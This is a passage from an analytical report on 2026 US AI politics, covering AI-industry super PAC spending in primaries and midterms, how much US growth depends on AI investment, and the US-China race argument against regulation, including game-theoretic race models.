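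Published totals for the race differ because they count different groups. Sledge's figure of $21.3 million covers only the two main networks. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million of it, and the rest matches the $13.2 million that Citation Needed's *Public First* records for Jobs and Democracy. Rogelberg's $27 million adds the other committees that supported Bores, which spent between $5 million and $6 million. Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* identifies two of these as You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, funded by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Guardrails Alliance added $285,000. The sources also disagree about Jobs and Democracy's spending, which Transformer puts at $15.0 million. That figure would raise the total for the two networks to about $23 million.

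It is unclear whether the attack worked. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors regulation, pointed out that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and credited the backlash with bringing him within a few thousand votes of victory (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). But little-known candidates often rise in the polls during a campaign, and Bores had $19 million of outside help. Observers had expected Lasher to win anyway. The margin was small enough that the attack ads might have decided the result, but they probably also drew much of the money that supported Bores.

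Deterrence depends mostly on what other legislators concluded. If an attack makes a candidate famous and attracts twice as much money from the other side, legislators should expect less damage from one, as in the invented example. Leading the Future seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. It did not celebrate Bores's defeat, and a person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to repeat such an attack, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI and was about to join OpenAI, suggested it was not crazy to argue that the group should have supported Bores. Carson called the race a tactical defeat but a strategic victory. Kovacevich was unimpressed, saying that people only need to spin when they do not succeed.

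Later filings support the view that Leading the Future gave up on attacks. By December 2026 it had spent $8.2 million opposing candidates and, to the nearest $100,000, all of it went against Bores. Fairshake, by comparison, had attacked three people as a warning to others.

### Why AI may be a harder subject than crypto

Piper attributes the failure to the fact that most voters were not paying attention to crypto, while Americans were beginning to care intensely about AI. A committee that attacks a candidate over an obscure issue frightens other politicians without angering many voters, but when the issue is familiar, voters may side with the candidate. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* also notes that only a small minority of Americans own crypto, whereas the AI industry was facing growing anger from both left and right.

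Polling only partly supports this. In a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, AI had grown in importance to voters more than any other issue, but it ranked 29th out of 39, so few people probably chose a candidate mainly because of AI policy. New York's 12th district was unusual because the press spent months covering the race as a battle over AI, and Democratic primary voters are especially wary of the industry. An attack on a less famous legislator might provoke no backlash.

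The committees seem to have preferred not to talk about AI. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, had collected more than 175 of their ads by August 2026, and most did not mention AI as a campaign issue. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for fighting MAGA, Trump's movement. Another, from the same network, called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior." Ads like these may help a candidate win without making AI more salient, though politicians who follow campaign finance will still know who paid for them.

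### The results by type of race

By early July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, two had yet to face theirs, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost. Headlines that March described the AI and crypto industries as having mostly lost in Illinois, where they spent nearly $20 million between them (Brown 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*). Much of the money spent on the losing side was Fairshake's, including $10.3 million on a failed attempt to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic Senate nomination.

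Leading the Future did worse in the November general election, where it chose three competitive races and lost all of them. It spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Estimates of that spending range from $3.2 million to $5.2 million, depending on when it was counted and whether the primary is included. The other two losing candidates were Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, both Republicans running for the House.

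This record of zero for three depends a little on definitions. White counts Leading the Future's spending on Buckhout as help in the primary, which Buckhout won. Gage counts the race as a loss, but also credits the network with a win outside the safe seats, by the Democrat Jared Moskowitz in Florida. Jay Feely, an Arizona Republican to whom the network had promised $600,000 for a primary, also lost in November. The overall picture stays the same, but with so few races, adding or removing one changes the record considerably.

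*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network spent about $10 million on the November general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the committees had realized how unpopular AI was. The committees may also have noticed that Republicans were heading for a bad year.

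Fairshake's results show why a committee's overall win rate is so uninformative. After the election, Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56%.

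On White's count, Fairshake won 84 of 92 races, or 91%. If it had lost all 18 competitive races, its win rate would still have been 80%. A committee can raise its win rate by giving a little money to more candidates who are almost sure to win. The amounts Fairshake spent are more informative, since about half of its $154.5 million went to support candidates who lost. The same caution applies to Leading the Future's 25 primary victories, because AI committees usually support incumbents, who rarely lose.

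### How much the Democratic wave explains

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November, so a committee that had supported Republicans in close races would have done badly whatever its position on AI. The table, which draws on Gage and White, gives the results of prominent general-election races in which the AI groups had supported a candidate, in some cases only during the primary. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that favors the industry.

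| Group | Position on AI rules | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light, and set by Congress | Moskowitz won | Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Light | None | Susan Collins, Mike Rogers, Ashley Hinson and Roger Marshall lost |
| Public First | Stronger | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter and Bob Brooks won | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost; Pete Ricketts won |

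All four Democrats won, and 11 of the 12 Republicans lost. The Republicans backed by Public First did almost as badly as those backed by the industry, so candidates' party predicted the results far better than their AI donors' views did. Leading the Future's three defeats are weak evidence that voters rejected its position on AI, but they do show that a few million dollars were not enough to elect a Republican in a year this bad for the party.

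In 2024, a good year for Republicans, Fairshake spent $40 million against Sherrod Brown, who lost. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and Brown won. The second result is hard to explain if money was the main cause of the first. Fairshake probably took credit in 2024 for a defeat that the national mood had largely caused, and the AI investors who copied its approach may have overestimated what such spending could do.

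The same caution applies to spending by the industry's opponents. All six candidates whom Tomorrow Together targeted lost, as did all five whom Guardrails Alliance targeted in the general election. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican who lost to Brown, so 10 candidates lost in all, nine of them Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. His defeat is harder to attribute to the wave, but one race is not enough evidence that the spending against him worked.

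Spending is another possible confounder. In the November 6 count that Gage used, groups that favored safety rules or opposed the industry had spent $44.4 million on federal races, against $27.9 million for the industry's side. The industry had expected to outspend everyone, and it could have lost because it did not. The gap was probably smaller, however. Citation Needed's *Networks* shows that Leading the Future had already spent $24.7 million by July, and about $10 million more in the general election would have taken it well past $27.9 million. Citation Needed put the network's total at $37.6 million in early December. The rival groups still at least matched the industry's spending, which crypto's opponents had not done against the crypto industry.

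### Deterrence that leaves no trace

Researchers cannot tell from Leading the Future's record whether the committee has frightened legislators out of introducing bills. If it had silenced a hundred of them, there would be almost nothing to count, because they would not have introduced their bills and the committee would have had no reason to attack them. Its record would then consist of easy victories and a few expensive fights. The actual record looks roughly like that, but it would also look like that if no legislator had been afraid.

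Scholars and campaigners disagree about how much effect to assume election spending has. Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune that the spending "will certainly have an effect" on votes in Congress. Tiffany Muller of End Citizens United, a group that opposes big money in politics, said the donors expect a return on their investment. Both claims are plausible, but neither is evidence that the money changed a particular vote, and donors who expect a return may not get one.

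The dates rule out the strongest version of the explanation. Trump withdrew the reporting duty seven months before Leading the Future existed, and as a second-term president he cannot run again. Legislators may already have been nervous about election spending after Fairshake's victories in 2024, particularly since Andreessen Horowitz had helped fund it. But that fear can explain at most Congress's inaction, and the AI committees can have added to it only from August 2025.

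Some politicians were not deterred. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. In Utah, the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against the AI super PACs' money and won a state Senate race in the same week as the New York primary. Carson said in July that members of Congress were introducing more AI bills than before. These examples don't show whether the threat of spending silenced other legislators, because they include only those who spoke up.

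A better test would compare legislators who faced different levels of risk. If deterrence works, members who expect a hard primary or a close general election should sponsor fewer AI bills than colleagues with similar views and safer seats. The difference should have grown after August 2025 and narrowed after June 2026, when Bores's near miss made an attack look less dangerous. Comparing members with similar views matters because those in close districts may be cautious about many subjects for reasons unrelated to AI.

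Spending on likely winners may have gained donors less influence than they hoped. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, the Republican favorite for governor of Florida. Public First also ran ads for Donalds, praising his apparent opposition to preemption, Leading the Future's main goal. Donalds also proposed federal legislation to regulate data centers. A front-runner courted by both sides can accept help from each without giving either much in return.

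Fear of election spending, like lobbying, is better suited to stopping laws than to passing them. To preempt state AI laws, members of Congress would have to vote in public for something the industry wants. The crypto industry did get a law through Congress, which suggests that campaign donations and the threat of spending against members can together win votes as well as discourage action. But crypto companies wanted a law that most voters would never notice, while the AI industry would need votes on an issue that voters have begun to follow.

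### How the industry explains the result, and its plans for 2028

Leading the Future did not accept that the midterms had proved its strategy wrong. It described its work as "a multi-cycle effort" and said that 2028 would show "who actually cares." Patience is reasonable, because the wave that defeated the Republicans it backed may have faded by then, and some of the candidates it helped in safe seats will have gained seniority. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

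Public First also plans to continue, despite the losses among the Republicans it backed. Carson said, "We showed our might." Guardrails Alliance still wants to make AI money "politically toxic." If it succeeds, even a friendly candidate in a safe seat may refuse the industry's help.

Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. Without new donations, that would pay for two more attacks as large as the one on Bores.

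## Economic dependence on AI investment as an explanation

Economic dependence could make officials cautious about restraining AI companies even if the companies spent nothing on lobbying or elections. According to this explanation, officials want the economy to grow, and AI companies' spending accounts for much of the growth, so officials avoid rules that might lead the companies to spend less.

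### Lindblom's argument

Charles Lindblom, the political scientist behind the idea of structural power, made the argument in "The Market as Prison" (1982), which the political philosopher Farrelly summarizes in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007). Voters tend to blame the government for unemployment and a weak economy, so officials who want to stay in office need growth. But private owners make most investment decisions, and a government in a market economy can't order them to build or hire, so it has to make investing attractive to them. If a new rule makes investment less profitable, some owners will invest less, people will lose their jobs, and voters may remove the officials responsible. Officials who foresee this will weaken the rule or never propose it.

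Investors can inflict this punishment without planning it, just by looking after their own money, whereas a super PAC must choose a target and pay for ads. Farrelly gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Many voters might like the idea, but no party would do it, because employers would cut jobs or move abroad.

Companies have more of this influence when they can leave more easily. Good Authority, a political science site, describes Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke's comparison of the American and British bank rescues during the 2008 financial crisis. The big American banks depended on the American market, so the Treasury could make all of them take government capital, even those that did not want it. When the head of Wells Fargo objected, Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson warned that regulators would declare the bank short of capital. British officials wanted HSBC to join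 their plan, but it had a large business abroad and refused. Culpepper and Reinke concluded that the American plan was the better deal for taxpayers.

AI companies can build data centers abroad. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) cites estimates that only about half of the world's data-center capacity is in the United States. Giving up American customers would be much harder, so a threat to leave should work better against limits on building data centers than against a rule requiring safety tests for every model sold in the country.

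Officials who fear losing investment also still have choices. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that the prospect of lower investment can put a problem on the agenda and rule out some responses, but does not determine which of the remaining responses a government chooses. An official worried about AI investment would reject a national ban on new data centers but might accept a modest testing law, and lobbying could then decide the outcome.

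### An official who made the argument

David Sacks came close to stating Lindblom's theory while he was the White House's adviser on AI. In November 2025 he warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards," according to Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks clarifies he remains opposed to AI bailouts*. Some people took this as a hint that the government would rescue AI companies in trouble. Sacks replied that he opposed a bailout and did not think the companies needed one.

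Near the end of his time in office, Sacks told technology executives and lawmakers that efforts to slow AI would damage growth. He left the post in March 2026 and made a stronger claim in May, writing that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." Bove (2026) reported in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* that Sacks acknowledged AI might be unpopular in polls but said economic growth was popular.

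These statements are evidence that at least one senior official thought this way, but they do not show that this reasoning caused the policy. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and anyone who opposes regulation for another reason will find growth a convenient argument.

The timing is also a problem for this explanation. Trump withdrew Biden's reporting duty in January 2025, ten months before Sacks warned of a recession and before any official statistics could have shown that AI investment was sustaining that year's growth. Large technology companies had already made $245 billion in capital expenditures in 2024, by Carpinelli and colleagues' count, so the new administration may have been acting on a forecast that growth would depend on AI investment.

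### Share of GDP and share of growth

Sacks's November warning cited a Wall Street Journal report on how much AI investment had contributed to the US economy in the first half of 2025. Asianet Newsable described the figure as nearly half of US gross domestic product (GDP), but it must have meant nearly half of GDP growth, because investment in information-processing equipment and software, which includes much besides AI, was only about 4% of GDP.

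A small part of the economy can account for a large part of total growth if it expands quickly. Its contribution in percentage points is its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. If AI investment is 4% of GDP and grows by 25% in a year, it contributes 0.04 × 25 = 1 percentage point, which is half of total growth if the whole economy grows by 2%. AI investment's share of growth can also be high because the rest of the economy is weak. If total growth were only 1.25%, the same AI investment would account for 80% of it.

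These shares can also add up to more than 100%, because other items, such as imports, can subtract from growth. In May, Sacks said that AI had accounted for 75% of growth in the first quarter of 2026. Bove shows where such a number could come from. Equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points when the economy grew by 2%, or 76% of growth. But consumer spending contributed 1.08 points, or 54% by the same method, which brings the total for the two shares to 130%.

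### Why imports matter

Much of the equipment in American data centers comes from abroad. GDP counts only domestic production, but the investment figures used to calculate it include foreign-made equipment, so imports "are a subtraction in the calculation of GDP" (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

Suppose companies buy $100 billion of data center equipment, $60 billion of it from foreign suppliers. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $60 billion, so GDP rises by $40 billion. If GDP grows by $200 billion in total that year, the equipment accounts for 50% of growth before subtracting imports (the gross figure) and 20% afterwards (the net figure).

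The net figure better indicates what American officials stand to lose from a cut in building. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make most of them, and Carpinelli and colleagues found that the servers the country imported in 2025 came largely from Mexico and Vietnam. A fall in orders would also reduce production in those countries.

### What the estimates count

The best-known estimate is by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Without them, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). His calculation did not subtract imports.

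Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, subtracted them and found that technology investment supplied around 20% of growth in the first nine months of 2025. Consumer spending contributed about four times as much.

In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, Knightley (2026) tried several definitions of AI investment on data for the second quarter of 2026. The broadest included medical instruments and photocopiers, which official statistics class as information-processing equipment. Knightley preferred to count only computers and software, and to subtract net imports (imports minus exports) of computers and chips. After allowing for ordinary office computing, he concluded that AI accounted for around a third of US economic growth.

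| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Net of imports? | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software | No | 92% |
| Evercore ISI, cited by Carpinelli and colleagues | First half of 2025 | AI-driven investment | No | 70% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software | Yes | About 20% |
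| Sacks | First quarter of 2026 | "AI"; the figure matches equipment, software, and research and development | No | 75% |
| Knightley, broadest | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Information-processing equipment, software and data-center construction | No | 50% |
| Knightley, narrower | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers and software | No | 44% |
| Knightley, preferred | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers and software | Yes | 36%, rounded down to a third |

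Furman's 92% also rests on figures that the government has since revised. At the time, they showed the economy shrinking at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and growing at 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%. The latest figures, charted in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, show growth of 0.1% and 4%, an average of about 2%. If technology's contribution stayed at roughly 1.5 points, its share of growth would now be a little over 70%.

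The Bank of Italy estimate may be too low. Statisticians may record some AI servers as supplies instead of investment, and counting investment alone leaves out the services that finished data centers sell. Carpinelli and colleagues also measured the output of technology industries, which supplied about 40% of growth in the first half of 2025, but that output includes plenty of work unrelated to AI.

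Knightley's higher figure does not prove that dependence grew between 2025 and 2026. He compared each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, while the Bank of Italy economists used quarter-to-quarter growth. He also adjusted imports for the surge in chip prices, which left less to subtract.

The research group Epoch AI measures data-center investment as a share of GDP rather than as a share of GDP growth. It projects the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending forward and attributes only the spending above that trend to AI, then adds data-center construction and networking equipment. This excludes all software and the computers that companies would probably have bought anyway, so the method should give a share of GDP well below 4%.

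In the most recent figures, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice the rate of the second. The government had first reported 3.4%, and Brown attributes the revision to consumer spending and business investment driven by AI and software. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4% in the first estimate. President Trump quickly mentioned the numbers to reporters, saying that the country was doing "unbelievably well."

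According to *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, foreign trade reduced growth that quarter by 3.21 percentage points. That figure covers all goods and services, so AI's net share can't be calculated from it.

The net estimates suggest that AI investment has recently supplied between a fifth and a third of American growth. That is a large share for such a small part of the economy, but much less than the three-quarters Sacks claimed.

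Even the net share overstates what the country would lose without the boom. Furman thought that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower without it, and that the resulting growth in other sectors might, very roughly, have made up half of the loss. Business investment outside technology shrank year on year for six consecutive quarters up to early 2026, and Knightley thinks the technology boom crowded it out. If the economy is growing by 2.1% a year, AI supplies a third of that (0.7 points), and other sectors would replace half of AI's contribution, growth without the boom would be about 0.35 points lower. A sudden collapse would hurt more, because other industries need time to expand.

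### The stock market

AI also supports the economy by raising share prices, because people who own shares spend more when their wealth rises and less when it falls. The Economic Policy Institute briefing *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* estimates that if share prices fell by a quarter, household spending would fall by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. American shares cost about 40 times companies' annual earnings, and a fall of that size would bring them to 30 times, slightly above the long-run average. Households own about $40 trillion in shares, so they would lose about $10 trillion. The standard estimate is that people spend about $0.02 less for each dollar of stock wealth they lose.

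The briefing concludes that a fall of this size would slow growth considerably but probably would not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. The calculation covers the whole stock market, and AI accounts for only part of the market's value.

In his slides for the same briefing, *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens added 0.35 points for unusually high investment in AI-related categories, for a total of about 1% of GDP. He called a shock of that size "halfway to recession," since the American economy can probably sustain growth of slightly less than 2% a year. He also called these estimates aggressive. Sacks's warning of a recession was therefore not absurd, but a recession would require both a crash in shares and an abrupt end to the investment boom, and perhaps some other weakness.

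Knightley's estimate of the wealth effect is lower, at 0.44% of GDP. Household financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since late 2022, and he assumes people spend only 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, because most of the gains go to rich households, which spend a smaller share of them. He also spreads the effect over three and a half years, while the think tank counts it all in one year.

Share prices may matter to officials more than these sums suggest. A company might take a year to cut its building plans in response to a new rule, but its shares can fall on the day officials propose it. But a government could avoid every rule and still face a crash, because investors might decide that AI will not be profitable enough. The Economic Policy Institute thinks this could happen even if the technology makes workers much more productive.

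### Rules that would not reduce building

Economic dependence gives officials a reason to avoid only those rules that would reduce investment, and many restraints might barely reduce it. A disclosure duty takes some of a developer's staff time. A safety test delays a new model, but data centers can keep earning money from existing models in the meantime. Demand for computing power is so high that a new data center could pay for itself in about a year, according to an estimate by Carpinelli and colleagues. They calculate that a rack of 72 advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for at least $6.6 million a year.

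A hypothetical case illustrates how much a developer might lose if its new model had to pass a test before release. The model would earn $12 billion more than the old one over the year before something better replaces it. Testing delays release by a month, which costs the developer $1 billion. If there is also a 5% chance that officials will block the model, the developer expects to lose another 0.05 × $11 billion = $0.55 billion. The total expected loss is $1.55 billion, or about 13% of the extra revenue. Some projects might no longer be worth doing, but a company that expected large profits would still build the model. The loss would be smaller if competitors had to take the same test, since customers could not switch to an untested rival.

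If officials are protecting investment, they should resist a limit on computing power much more than they resist testing, because the limit restricts building directly. The same applies to a licensing system in which officials refuse most applications, or take so long to decide that investors cannot predict when a model will go on sale.

The withdrawal of Biden's reporting duty does not fit this pattern well, because the duty threatened hardly any investment. One could answer that investors care about where regulation is heading. But if officials can treat any mild rule as a first step toward a severe one, economic dependence can explain the rejection of every rule and no longer predicts which ones will pass.

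### Perceived dependence and its sources

Fairfield pointed out that structural power depends on what officials fear, so their beliefs about AI investment matter more than economists' findings. An official who has read that AI supplied 92% of growth will be more cautious about restraining AI developers than one who has read that it supplied 20%, although much of the gap between the two figures comes from how economists treat imports.

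Companies and their allies encourage the higher estimates. The Economic Policy Institute mentions headlines about Meta's plan to spend $600 billion in the United States. Such plans typically cover many years, and some of the money would have gone to other computing equipment anyway. The American Edge Project, a technology industry advocacy group, predicted that data centers would create almost 700,000 permanent jobs and 4.7 million temporary ones. Bove contrasts this prediction with research from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, which found that the local benefits of a large data center fall substantially once construction ends.

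This explanation overlaps with lobbying to the extent that officials hold back because of exaggerated claims like these. Better statistics could correct the exaggeration, but the part of the dependence that is real would need a different remedy.

### Voters who do not feel the benefit

Lindblom's argument assumes that voters punish officials when investment falls and jobs disappear. But AI investment has raised GDP without creating many jobs outside construction. Bove reports that the country added only 156,000 jobs in 2025, one of the weakest years in decades, and that employment outside health care fell. When Knightley wrote, AI had been the most common reason employers gave for layoffs five months in a row, although some may have used it as an excuse. Many voters could reasonably think that slowing AI would protect their jobs.

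Most voters do not benefit from higher share prices either. According to Knightley, the top fifth of households by income hold 72% of the country's wealth, and the bottom three-fifths hold 15%. Officials may still fear a crash, because rich households' spending supports other people's jobs and rich people donate to campaigns. But a crash is a less direct threat than a factory closing in a legislator's district.

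The harms of the boom are easier to notice. Furman's reasoning implies that demand from data centers has raised electricity prices and interest rates for everybody else. Rainey reports that home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026 as data centers crowded it out. Local officials face residents who object to their power bills or to construction next door, and some places have put data centers on the ballot. A town that badly needs tax revenue may still want a data center. Economic dependence can therefore lead a mayor and a president, or two neighboring towns, to take opposite positions.

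### What would count against this explanation

The strongest evidence against this explanation would be a government that knowingly accepted a large loss of AI investment to restrain developers, without a war or disaster forcing it to. An ordinary law requiring testing would not be enough, because officials might have thought it would not hurt investment. Researchers would need to find out what officials expected at the time, for example from internal forecasts or budget documents.

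A government that kept rejecting rules it believed would cost nothing would be evidence against this explanation. If officials blocked a testing law despite having read a credible forecast that it would leave investment unchanged, they must have had another motive. The reporting duty is the nearest case so far, but it is not known how much the administration expected it to cost.

If dependence on AI investment drives policy, governments should become more reluctant to act as AI's share of growth rises. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 fit this explanation poorly, because the boom was already well established. But the restrictions affected particular models, not data center construction, so officials may have thought the economic risk was small.

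A collapse in AI investment would be harder to interpret, because Lindblom's theory is compatible with two opposite responses. Officials might feel free to restrain an industry that no longer supplied much growth, or they might offer it looser rules in the hope that it would start building again, as governments often do for struggling industries.

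## Competition with China as an explanation, and the test of chip exports

Many officials who worry about losing AI investment at home also argue that if the United States slows its own AI developers, Chinese developers may overtake them. This argument can persuade officials who owe the industry nothing, including some who believe that advanced AI is dangerous. Decisions about chip exports also make the argument easier to test than most.

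### The case against slowing alone

American regulators could order OpenAI to test a model before releasing it, but they cannot inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou. A US law would reduce the risk from American models but not from Chinese ones. If the law also delayed American models, China would gain time to catch up.

How much this matters depends on what a lead is worth. In the most dramatic version of the argument, the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, gains a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for such an advantage, which would leave the country that came second with no defense. The system's military value would have to arrive in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the system would have to defeat existing deterrents,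 above all the threat of nuclear retaliation.

Most American politicians who mention China have something less extreme in mind, such as better weapons, faster growth and the power to set technical standards. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere." *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the warning to dispute it. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on international political economy to argue more generally that governments gain power abroad from large companies at home, so they have a reason to rely on those companies and remove obstacles in their way.

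A government can accept this argument without doubting the danger. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also estimates that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

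### When it makes sense to slow down

Whether two rivals can avoid a race depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. The table shows two rankings, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), for a government that can either race or slow down.

| Outcome for the government | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
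| It slows down and the rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for each government whatever its rival does. Racing gives a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both governments therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Promises to slow down don't help, because each government gains by breaking its own.

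In the trust dilemma, a government should race if it expects its rival to race and slow down if it expects its rival to slow down. Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better if *p* is above 50%.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma with a much larger reward for cooperation. They assign a payoff of 10 to slowing down together, 2 to racing alone, 1 to both racing and 0 to slowing down alone. With those payoffs, slowing down is better whenever *p*, the probability that the other side also slows down, is above one-ninth, or about 11%. An agreement could therefore hold even if inspectors missed some violations.

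The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma differ only in whether a government would rather win alone or have nobody race, and that depends largely on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose winning alone is worth 4 if the AI stays under control and 0 if it doesn't, while slowing down together is worth 3. If the probability of losing control is *q*, the expected value of winning alone is 4(1 − *q*), which is less than 3 when *q* is above 25%. An official who puts that probability at 5% therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 40% faces a trust dilemma.

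Other fears can have the same effect. Katzke and Futerman think a race could provoke a preemptive attack by the losing side, and that whoever controlled the winning system could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that the United States might also lose the race.

But even in a trust dilemma, a government that distrusts its rival will race. Rivalry can therefore explain weak restraint whichever game officials think they are playing, as long as they do not expect China to slow down.

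### A model of how much safety competitors give up

Governments and companies also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity *e*, between 0 (they do not care who succeeds) and 1 (they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

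If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more. For two fully hostile teams and *μ* = 1, the safety level is one-half, so the probability of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the probability is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that better information usually makes the race more dangerous. When the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close competitor cuts precautions to stay ahead.

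The model's assumptions also illustrate the case against unilateral restraint. If one of the two hostile teams took every precaution while the other kept its safety level at one-half, the careful team would win one race in eight instead of one in two. The probability of disaster would fall only from 50% to about 44%, because the less careful team would usually win.

The same model also contains an argument for restraint. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to complete safety. A fully hostile team that is 0.6 ahead takes twice the precautions of one that is 0.3 ahead. A government that wants its developers to be careful therefore has a reason to hold its rival back, for example by denying it chips. Export controls would complement safety tests at home. The model has only one race and one winner, so its percentages illustrate this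 logic and do not estimate real risks.

### China as an argument against regulation

In his Paris speech about AI opportunity, Vice President Vance also warned other governments against working with authoritarian regimes on AI. According to Arbel and Tokson, he later raised the concern that if Americans paused for safety, they could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

David Sacks applied the argument to ordinary legislation. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said he worried that "we could lose the AI race" if the states had 1,200 different AI laws (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

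Sacks also used China to defend the withdrawal of Biden's reporting duty. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he said that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same." But DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, so the model is unlikely to have prompted the decision.

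*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a consensus among Republicans and Democrats that regulation must not stop the United States from outcompeting China. Republicans tend to warn against regulating too much, while Democrats often say that well-designed rules could help American companies.

Companies have used the argument for longer than either administration has. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI."

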